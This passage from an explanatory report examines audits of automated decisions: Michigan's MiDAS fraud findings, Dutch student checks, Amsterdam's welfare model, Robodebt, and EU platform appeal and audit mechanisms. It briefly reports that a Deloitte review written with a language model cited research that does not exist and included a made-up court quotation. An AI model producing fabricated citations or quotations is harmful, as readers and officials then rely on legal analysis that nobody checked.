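
Later accounts disagree about who conducted the review. A federal appeals court credited the Auditor General, but Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the unemployment agency did it with the US Department of Labor. They examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). The review was therefore largely a self-audit, and its result was far worse for the agency than anything the appointed auditor had published.

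The figure covers only part of the accusations. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that the 2016 review dealt with cases the computer had decided alone. The agency then reviewed the rest, including those in which staff had played some part. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

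| Unappealed fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decided by the computer alone** | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
| **Started by the computer, then sent to staff** | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| **Total** | 62,784 | About 44,100 | 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases all belong in the top row, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer's other findings. Several writers overstate the error share by applying the 93% figure to every MiDAS accusation. The usual figure of 40,000 people is also approximate, because the agency counted 49,910 people accused during the period, some of them more than once, in its final report.

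An error rate of 70% is still very high, and it covers cases that were not settled on appeal, which appeal statistics usually leave out. Fewer than 5,000 cases, about 7% of the total, had been settled through appeals. An agency that treated the other 93% as accepted, and therefore correct, would have missed about 44,000 false findings.

According to the agency, most of the people cleared of fraud had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The fraud findings against them were wrong because both fraud and its penalty required intent. A claimant could be innocent of fraud and still owe the overpayment. In other cases, there was no overpayment.

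The agency was wrong in 44% of the cases its employees had handled, so adding human review alone couldn't solve the problem. The error rate was 85% in cases the computer settled alone, but the gap doesn't measure how many errors staff prevented, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

In May 2017, when the agency had reviewed about half of the staff-assisted cases, it reported that 72% of the reversals came from averaging quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed these cases unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which many never did. This put the burden of proof back on the accuser, and probably cleared some people who had cheated.

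### What the accused got back

The agency refunded $20.8 million, less than $500 for each reversed finding, partly because it had never collected much of the money it demanded. It owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals it had made by May 2017. A person could also lose a home or a job offer over a debt that the agency later cancelled without paying anything back.

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It read his evidence and withdrew the accusation only in September 2015. It then returned the money, and he sued over how the agency had taken it.

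The state fought that lawsuit for years. A lower court ruled that Bauserman and two other claimants had sued too late. In 2019 the state Supreme Court held that the six-month deadline ran from when the agency took a person's property, so Bauserman's claim and one other could proceed but the third could not. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to a fair process. Two of the three dissenting judges thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older legal test and refused damages in this case.

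The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people would share the money and that all would receive more than they had lost. The average payment is $6,250 before legal fees, with extra for those who suffered a traumatic event such as losing a home.

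Most of the accused got nothing from this settlement. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that it covered people who were forced to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. Two of the companies that worked on MiDAS settled a separate case for a combined $180,000.

The legislature also required that a person take part in fraud findings and cut the maximum penalty to 100%. But Kohl, who represented some of the accused, reports that the agency still treats a finding as final if the claimant missed the 30-day deadline to appeal, even if the letter went to an old address. Some people were still losing part of their wages to these debts in 2024.

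### Home checks on Dutch students

In the Netherlands, students who live away from home can receive a larger grant than those who live with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk score to help decide whose address to check. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Employees then chose students to investigate, and an inspector could visit the address and question the neighbours.

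In June 2023, journalists reported that students with a migrant background were heavily over-represented among those accused of cheating. DUO stopped using the score and asked Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to examine it. DUO commissioned the audit, but the press had already made the problem public and the agency had little to gain from a lenient report.

DUO didn't record students' ethnic background, so Algorithm Audit used totals from the national statistics office, which could link DUO's records to its own data without identifying anyone. Students with a non-European migrant background were much more likely to receive high scores and home checks. They were more likely to be in vocational education and to live near their parents, and both raised a student's score.

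The auditors also tried a method that needs no data on ethnicity. Software sorted more than 250,000 students into clusters with similar characteristics. The cluster that the score treated worst was students in vocational education who lived close to their parents. This result alone isn't surprising, because the score used those characteristics. It was useful because national statistics showed that the cluster resembled the groups with more migrant students. An auditor without such statistics could use the method to decide what to investigate, but not to prove ethnic bias.

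The education minister apologised in March 2024. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* (2024) reported the ministry's admission that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" had been more likely to receive home visits. The score didn't include surnames, so here too an assurance about the inputs would have been true but misleading. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) called the system discriminatory.

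In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each. It cancelled the fines and repayments that rested on these checks, whether or not the student had cheated. The audit had shown that DUO chose students unfairly, but it had not established how many of the accusations were false, and nobody could still check where a student had lived in 2014. Blanket repayment was quicker than Michigan's case-by-case review and reached people who had lost their paperwork, but it also refunded some students who had broken the rules.

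In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending independently, tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and security. Only three met them all. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems in central government and reported that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half. Such reviews can find a safeguard missing from dozens of agencies at once, but they don't re-examine individual decisions, so they can't identify who should be repaid.

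### Amsterdam tests a model and drops it

Amsterdam tried to find the faults in its welfare model before anyone had to be compensated. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the model, Smart Check, which was meant to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's existing investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

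The developers chose a type of model that people can interpret and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out age, gender, nationality and postcode. The city consulted its data protection officer, an official privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to remove some of the characteristics used to score applicants. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with it.

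The city had chosen a demanding measure of fairness, the share of people in each group who would be wrongly investigated. In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few deployers do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

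The developers then reweighted the past applications used in training. Among those with serious errors, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to applicants with a Western one. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and it seemed 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

Those results did not hold in 2023, when the city ran almost 1,600 new applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at choosing them. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Reporters who analysed the data found that it wrongly flagged parents more often too, which the city hadn't checked.

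The project's manager wanted another year to improve the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, saying it would have been very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The British benefits department, by contrast, kept using its advances model after finding large disparities.

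It was easier for Amsterdam to act on a bad result because the city had said in advance how it would measure fairness, caseworkers were still doing the job, and no budget depended on the projected savings. A 2019 scandal over false fraud accusations against parents claiming childcare benefits had also brought down the national government, so a biased model was a serious political risk.

Stopping the software didn't make Amsterdam's checks fair, because the city went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions its own test had found biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, argue that agencies need clear benchmarks to tell whether people or software are more likely to wrongly deprive someone of benefits. Amsterdam had compared the two, but it used the results only to judge the software.

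### Robodebt and Australia's welfare penalties

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no machine learning, averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights. It demanded money back if the average was higher than the income the person had declared. MiDAS made the same mistake with quarterly wages, and Gilman sees "striking similarities" between the two cases.

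The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, examined Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2017 but did not settle whether its use of income averaging was lawful. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that it was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of that amount. It refunded the money it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action.

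The later royal commission into Robodebt, led by former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman was independent of the departments but had relied on them for information. Holmes had the power to compel documents and testimony. The commission's evidence supported a second claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

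Australia's welfare computer system automatically suspends payments to jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements, and repeated failures can lead to cancellation. A law that took effect in April 2022 required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the system and the procedures around it did not change. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that 964 people's payments had been cancelled unlawfully before the department paused cancellations in July 2024.

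The department also paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system. The report, published in July 2025, found that the department couldn't properly trace the system's rules back to the law, and that the system was designed on the assumption that people were at fault. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited research that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from the Robodebt court case. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of its fee.

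The department said the recommendations still stood. They may well be right, since the Ombudsman had separately found that the system didn't follow the law. But readers can't rely on a report's legal analysis if no one checked that the judge had said the words it quoted. An outsider found the errors only because the department had published the report, which is a practical argument for publishing commissioned audits in full.

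### The agencies' case for fraud controls

Agencies reply that fraud hurts claimants as well as taxpayers. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities and automated software to claim American unemployment benefits. Gilman cites an official estimate of $100–135 billion in fraud, or 11–15% of benefits paid. People whose identities criminals have used may have trouble making a genuine claim, and staff handling false claims have less time for real ones. Ho and colleagues report that some states received up to 33 times their normal number of claims, and that for much of 2020 more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money.

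Steve Gray, one of the two advocates who wrote the 2015 warning about MiDAS, later became director of Michigan's unemployment agency. Bridge Michigan reports that under Gray the agency removed fraud controls from the system during the pandemic to pay people faster. The fund that pays the benefits fell from $4.6 billion at the end of 2019 to less than $1 billion a year later, though the surge in genuine claims would have drained it anyway. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*, the state was unlikely to recover most of the $3.9 billion. Improper payments also include honest mistakes, so the figure isn't a measure of fraud.

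This is a good argument for checking identities before paying a claim, but a much weaker one for MiDAS, which searched old records and fined people whose identities the agency already knew. An agency can also delay a suspicious payment for a few days without accusing anyone, and an auditor can then count how many genuine claimants had to wait.

### Conditions for correction

Even when an audit correctly identifies a system's errors, the people harmed may still owe the debts. They first need someone with the power to reopen closed cases. Under ordinary appeal rules, most of the false findings in Michigan would have stood, because so many people learned of the accusation after the 30-day deadline. Reopening should also be automatic, because people who moved house or never understood the letter would miss out again if they had to apply.

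An audit report should also name the person responsible for each correction and give a deadline, so that a legislature knows whom to contact if nothing happens. Michigan's replies to the Auditor General in 2016 mostly described how it would handle future cases. The review of old cases sped up after the governor put Wanda Stokes in charge of the department responsible for the agency. In May 2017 Stokes publicly promised to finish by the end of July, and the agency announced the results on 11 August.

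Michigan's legislature took $10 million from the penalty fund in the same month that the 93% figure became public, which left less money for refunds. An agency could instead hold back part of the penalties it collects until those penalties can no longer be corrected. If it collects $10 million a year and a re-review suggests that 20% of its fraud findings are wrong, it should keep at least $2 million in reserve, and more if the wrongly accused tend to pay larger penalties. The reserve would also keep the state from depending on income it may have to return.

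The last condition is that someone outside the agency repeats the check. Michigan upheld about 18,700 fraud findings in its own review. An outside panel could have reread a random 400 of them, and if 10% had been wrong, that would have suggested that nearly 1,900 more people were falsely accused. Later lawsuits suggest that the agency needed outside supervision. In one, claimants said it had made them repay benefits before their appeals were decided, and the state agreed to pay $55 million. In another, plaintiffs allege that it broke a 2017 settlement by continuing to improperly freeze benefits and demand repayments.

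## Auditing content moderation appeals

A platform gains little from wrongly removing a post, unlike an insurer, which keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim. But the platform saves money when it rejects appeals automatically instead of paying someone to review them. Keeping a doubtful post offline may also reduce the platform's legal risk. However, a user who loses posts or an account may leave, and the platform then loses the advertising income from that user.

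### What each error costs a platform

Suppose a human review costs €1 and one appeal in five is valid. If each wrongly suspended account would have earned the platform €50 from advertising, reviewing 100 appeals costs €100 and recovers €1,000. If the appeals concern single posts worth 5 cents each, the same reviews recover €1. A platform that considered only the money would review appeals from popular accounts carefully and hardly look at appeals over single posts by people with few followers. It would also neglect languages with few speakers, because it would have to employ reviewers for a small number of appeals.

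A platform can have a financial incentive to leave reported content up. If it wrongly rejects a user's report of a fraudulent advertisement, the advertiser keeps paying. Reuters, citing internal documents, reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, and that it banned advertisers only when its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive, and said the documents gave a selective view.

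Reuters also described an internal estimate from 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages. Meta earns no advertising fee from messages, so the cost of reviewing reports may matter as much as advertising revenue in explaining why valid reports are rejected.

A platform would probably be slowest to find two kinds of error: wrongly removing single posts from small accounts, and rejecting valid reports about advertisers who spend a lot. An auditor should sample each kind separately, because an average over all appeals could hide them.

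### Complaining to the platform

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides three checks on the largest platforms' decisions. The first is the platform's own complaint system, which works in four steps:

1. The platform tells the user why it removed the post or suspended the account, and whether it used automation.
2. The user has at least six months to complain, free of charge. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too.
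3. The platform decides the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff. It can't leave the decision to software alone.
4. It tells the user the result, and where else to take the dispute, without undue delay.

In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users couldn't explain why they were appealing or supply evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A second reviewer therefore had little more to go on than the first, so an appeal mostly tested whether the two agreed.

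On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. It must also cut the number of clicks needed to report illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two.

These changes improve the evidence but don't settle who reads it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, reports that Meta apparently also uses automation to handle complaints about account suspensions. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to explain who will examine the files and what part software will play. The group documented more than 360 cases in EU countries this year, and account holders told it that their attempts to use the DSA had mostly failed. These cases can't show how common wrongful suspensions are, because people contact the group when they have a problem.

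The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found that Meta complies with all the reporting rules. The Commission has no open case on Meta's content moderation or complaint handling, though it can start one.

### The yearly audit

The second check is an outside audit. Every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire and pay an auditor once a year. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. It can audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, whereas Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years and still produced false reports.

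For each legal obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. The EU's audit rules, reproduced by Eurlexa, require a "high but not absolute" level of assurance. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform has a month to say how it will act on them or why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and its response.

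DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors that the social media platforms chose for the first round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the results of the second round.

| Platform | Auditor in the first round (2024) | Overall opinion in the second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook and Instagram** | EY | None given |
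| **YouTube** | EY | Negative |
| **Pinterest** | EY | Negative |
| **Snapchat** | EY | Positive with comments |
| **TikTok** | KPMG | Negative |
| **LinkedIn** | Deloitte | Negative |
| **X** | FTI Consulting | Negative, from a new auditor, BDO |

In the second round, auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, but they gave positive opinions on 79% of the individual obligations and negative ones on only 6%. A few failures are enough to make the overall opinion negative, so critics and platforms can each quote an accurate figure that supports their case.

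Complaint handling was one of the weaker areas. The share of services that received a negative audit opinion on telling users the outcome of a complaint rose from 15% to 24%. Most negative opinions on complaints concerned delay. Some platforms answered late, and some restricted the disputed content or account data too early. Forty-three percent of services failed the requirement to tell people the decision on a report and how to challenge it.

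Auditors were much more positive about compliance with the rule against leaving complaints to software, giving about 90% of services a fully positive opinion. This seems to conflict with users' accounts of automated rejections, but both could be true if a platform has qualified supervisors who seldom look at a case. An auditor could check for this using timestamps, as with Cigna's batch denials.

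If an audit measures how quickly a platform answers appeals but doesn't re-review the rejected ones, the platform could improve its results by rejecting the same valid appeals faster.

### Where auditors gave no opinion

EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion in 2025 because the Commission was investigating so many aspects of them. X was also under investigation, but BDO responded by giving it a negative overall opinion, even though BDO rated no single obligation worse than "positive with comments". Readers can't compare the two results because the auditors treated open investigations differently.

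An auditor has some reason to wait for the regulator, which may have evidence the auditor lacks. But if the auditor says nothing about the matters under investigation, the audit is least informative where the regulator has most doubts. The auditor could instead publish its test results and withhold only the legal conclusion. Zalando's auditors also gave no opinion on many of the online clothes shop's obligations, but they did so because they lacked sufficient evidence.

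X switched auditors from FTI to BDO after FTI's critical first-round audit, which raises the concern that clients may shop for a lenient firm. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) described the switch as an apparent attempt at "hitting the reset button" on a mechanism that was already fragile. X may also have corrected some of the faults FTI found. An outside recheck of a few obligations could distinguish lenient auditing from real improvement, but the audit system doesn't include one.

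Some platforms keep the same auditor. Google appointed EY again for its second audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor can therefore give a bad opinion and still keep the client. Scott and Jahangir's findings come from the third round, and some platforms had not yet published their reports at the start of December 2026.

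KPMG, which audited TikTok in the first round, sees steady improvement but complains that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently and that the rules on broad social risks are open to subjective interpretation. It wants more guidance, which would make audits easier to compare. But if the guidance covered only procedure, still nobody would reread appeals.

Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of very large services in August 2026, so they will need audits too.

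### Outside bodies that decide disputes

The third check covers individual decisions. A user can take a dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The body asks the platform for the content, compares the decision with the platform's rules or the law, and gives both sides its opinion. The platform has to engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the opinion.

Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies and covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took 65 days on average to decide one. It had reached 10,285 decisions by the end of March:

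| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Overturned after reviewing the content** | 1,714 | 17% |
| **Upheld after reviewing the content** | 1,193 | 12% |
| **Default decision for the user, because the platform didn't send the content** | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it could review. Including default decisions would raise that to 88%, but a default shows only that the platform sent nothing. If the centre had seen the content in every case, its overturn rate could have been between 17% and 88%.

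The missing content is concentrated in account suspensions:

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after reviewing the content | Overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The platform removed a post** | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| **The platform left up a reported post** | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| **The platform suspended an account** | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

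Meta supplied the content at issue in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes send only the user's profile text, or say they can't find the post that led to the suspension. That may be true in some cases, since a suspension can follow from a pattern of behaviour instead of one post. But a platform can't show that a suspension was right without producing its evidence.

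The 35% figure for suspensions is therefore weak evidence that platforms suspend accounts more carefully than they remove posts. A platform that answers only when it expects to win would get the same result. The dispute body could reduce this problem by picking 200 suspensions at random and asking the regulator to make the platform supply the files for all of them. Even then, the files would cover only people who reached the centre, who differ from other users much as patients who appeal differ from those who don't.

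The results for advertising don't clearly show that platforms protect paying customers. The centre overturned 15 of 30 decisions to leave up paid content, and 36 of 45 decisions to leave up suspected scams. With only 30 cases, the 50% overturn rate for paid content has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. To test whether platforms favour advertisers, an auditor would need more cases, sorted by how much each advertiser spends.

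Platforms often do not act on decisions in a user's favour. The centre reviewed more than 1,000 disputes brought by three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech, and sided with the groups in 68% of them. It knew of only a handful of cases in which the platform had followed its decision. TikTok did restore the content of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture after about three months.

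### Who pays the dispute bodies

Users pay a dispute body nothing or a small fee, and the platform pays most of the cost. If the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees. Users who lose normally don't have to reimburse the platform.

Critics argue that this gives the bodies an interest of their own. More disputes bring in more fees, and users choose which body to go to, so a body known for siding with users will attract more of them. This is the reverse of the Gujarat problem, because the complainant chooses who decides the case. At a hypothetical fee of €100 per decision, Appeals Centre Europe's 10,285 decisions would have brought in about €1 million. If it charged the same fee for default decisions, they would account for more than two-thirds of that sum while requiring much less work.

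The DSA limits this incentive. A body can't charge platforms more than its costs, can't tie its decision-makers' pay to the outcome, and must be financially independent of both sides. But a non-profit body may still want to grow, and staff whose jobs depend on a steady flow of disputes have an interest in maintaining that flow.

Appeals Centre Europe doesn't automatically side with whoever complains. It upheld all 19 decisions to leave up posts reported under the rules on restricted goods, and 69% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation. Its 59% overturn rate could still come from leniency towards users, or from bad decisions by platforms or users bringing strong cases. A regulator could test for leniency by sending the same 200 disputes to several bodies without naming the platform. If one body sided with users in 60% of them and the others in 40%, the difference couldn't be due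 to the cases. The regulator could also assign disputes at random, to stop users from choosing the body most likely to side with them.

The centre is also financially linked to Meta, because it started with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. This might bias it the other way, in Meta's favour, but its high overturn rates for Facebook and Instagram show little sign of that.

### Meta's Oversight Board

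Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its hardest moderation decisions. The company pays for the Board through a trust and can't take the money back. Meta helped choose the first members, but the Board and the trustees now select new ones. Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the Board's advice on policy.

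This makes the Board more independent than a commissioned auditor, since Meta can't dismiss its members over one ruling. But it is less independent than an appointed auditor, because it will eventually need more money from Meta and sees only the internal information Meta provides.

The Board takes very few cases. It reported receiving nearly 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and issuing 12 full decisions, about one for every 108,000 appeals. It overturned Meta in 9 of the 12. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals, issued 53 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in roughly 90% of them.

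Neither percentage measures Meta's error rate, because the Board picks cases that are difficult or that affect many people. An ordinary, correct removal of spam has almost no chance of being selected. The Board also changed its methods between those two years. In 2023 it began issuing short decisions in cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake after the Board asked about the post. These count as overturned, so the percentage could rise without any change in how Meta moderates.

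In 2022 the Board shortlisted 50 cases and questioned Meta about them, and Meta decided before any ruling that it had been wrong in 32. All of the users in those 32 cases had already been through Meta's own appeal process or had no appeal available, so the closer review found errors that Meta had missed earlier. The other 1.3 million appeals did not get this closer review. If the Board also reviewed 400 rejected appeals chosen at random each year, it could estimate the error share to within about 5 percentage points.

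### Errors by language and group

The clearest evidence of unequal errors by language comes from an audit that Meta commissioned after the Oversight Board recommended one. The consultancy BSR examined how Meta had moderated posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. One reason was that Meta had software for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found no intent to discriminate.

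Software can also treat dialects of one language differently. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as other tweets. The models learned this tendency from the people who labelled the training data. If a platform compares such a model only with its own moderators' decisions, the errors they share will count as agreement.

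Appeals Centre Europe's disputes give weaker evidence about smaller European languages. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants and religious minorities. Automated filters had missed these posts or the platforms had never assessed them. The centre overturned the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed, compared with 64% for the Polish group "NEVER AGAIN" and 70% for all reported hate speech left online. These differences may come from how carefully each group picked its cases, and no one submitted matching posts in English or German.

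The DSA already requires the largest platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. KPMG found that some had not done so. Auditors gave three services a negative opinion on that part of the reporting rules and seven a positive opinion with comments. According to the European Commission, platforms published their first reports in a common format in February 2026. The common format should make gaps easier to spot.

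A proper comparison would be affordable. Rereading 680 rejected appeals in each of the EU's 24 official languages would cover 16,320 cases. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every case, the work would take 2,720 hours and cost about €110,000 at €40 an hour. Finding enough qualified reviewers for Maltese or Irish might be harder than paying them, and some languages may not have 680 rejected appeals a year.

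### What outside researchers can test

Researchers without special access can report several hundred posts that clearly break the rules and count how many the platform leaves up, or post the same harmless sentence in several languages and see which versions it removes. They can't sample real removals, because removed posts are no longer public.

Under the DSA, eligible researchers can get data that is already public, and researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study risks to society. Only a request for internal data could provide a random sample of removed posts and rejected appeals. The researchers would also need the original post and the user's explanation, since the platform's label for the violation may be wrong.

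A platform's code is a poor substitute for those cases. X has voluntarily published much of the code that chooses which posts people see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 points where the working system depended on a model, list, setting or service that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder after X built its language model, Grok, into them. An outsider also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. An auditor can use the study to identify which missing parts to ask for, but not to work out how many posts X wrongly filtered out.

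In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok's procedures for access to public data often left researchers with "partial or unreliable data", according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including restricting researchers' access to public data.

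X then proposed an action plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X agreed to process researchers' applications faster, give them free access to public data and stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. An outside audit will check the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the audit measures insufficient. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must take into account. X must make the changes by mid-January 2027 and then submit the audit.
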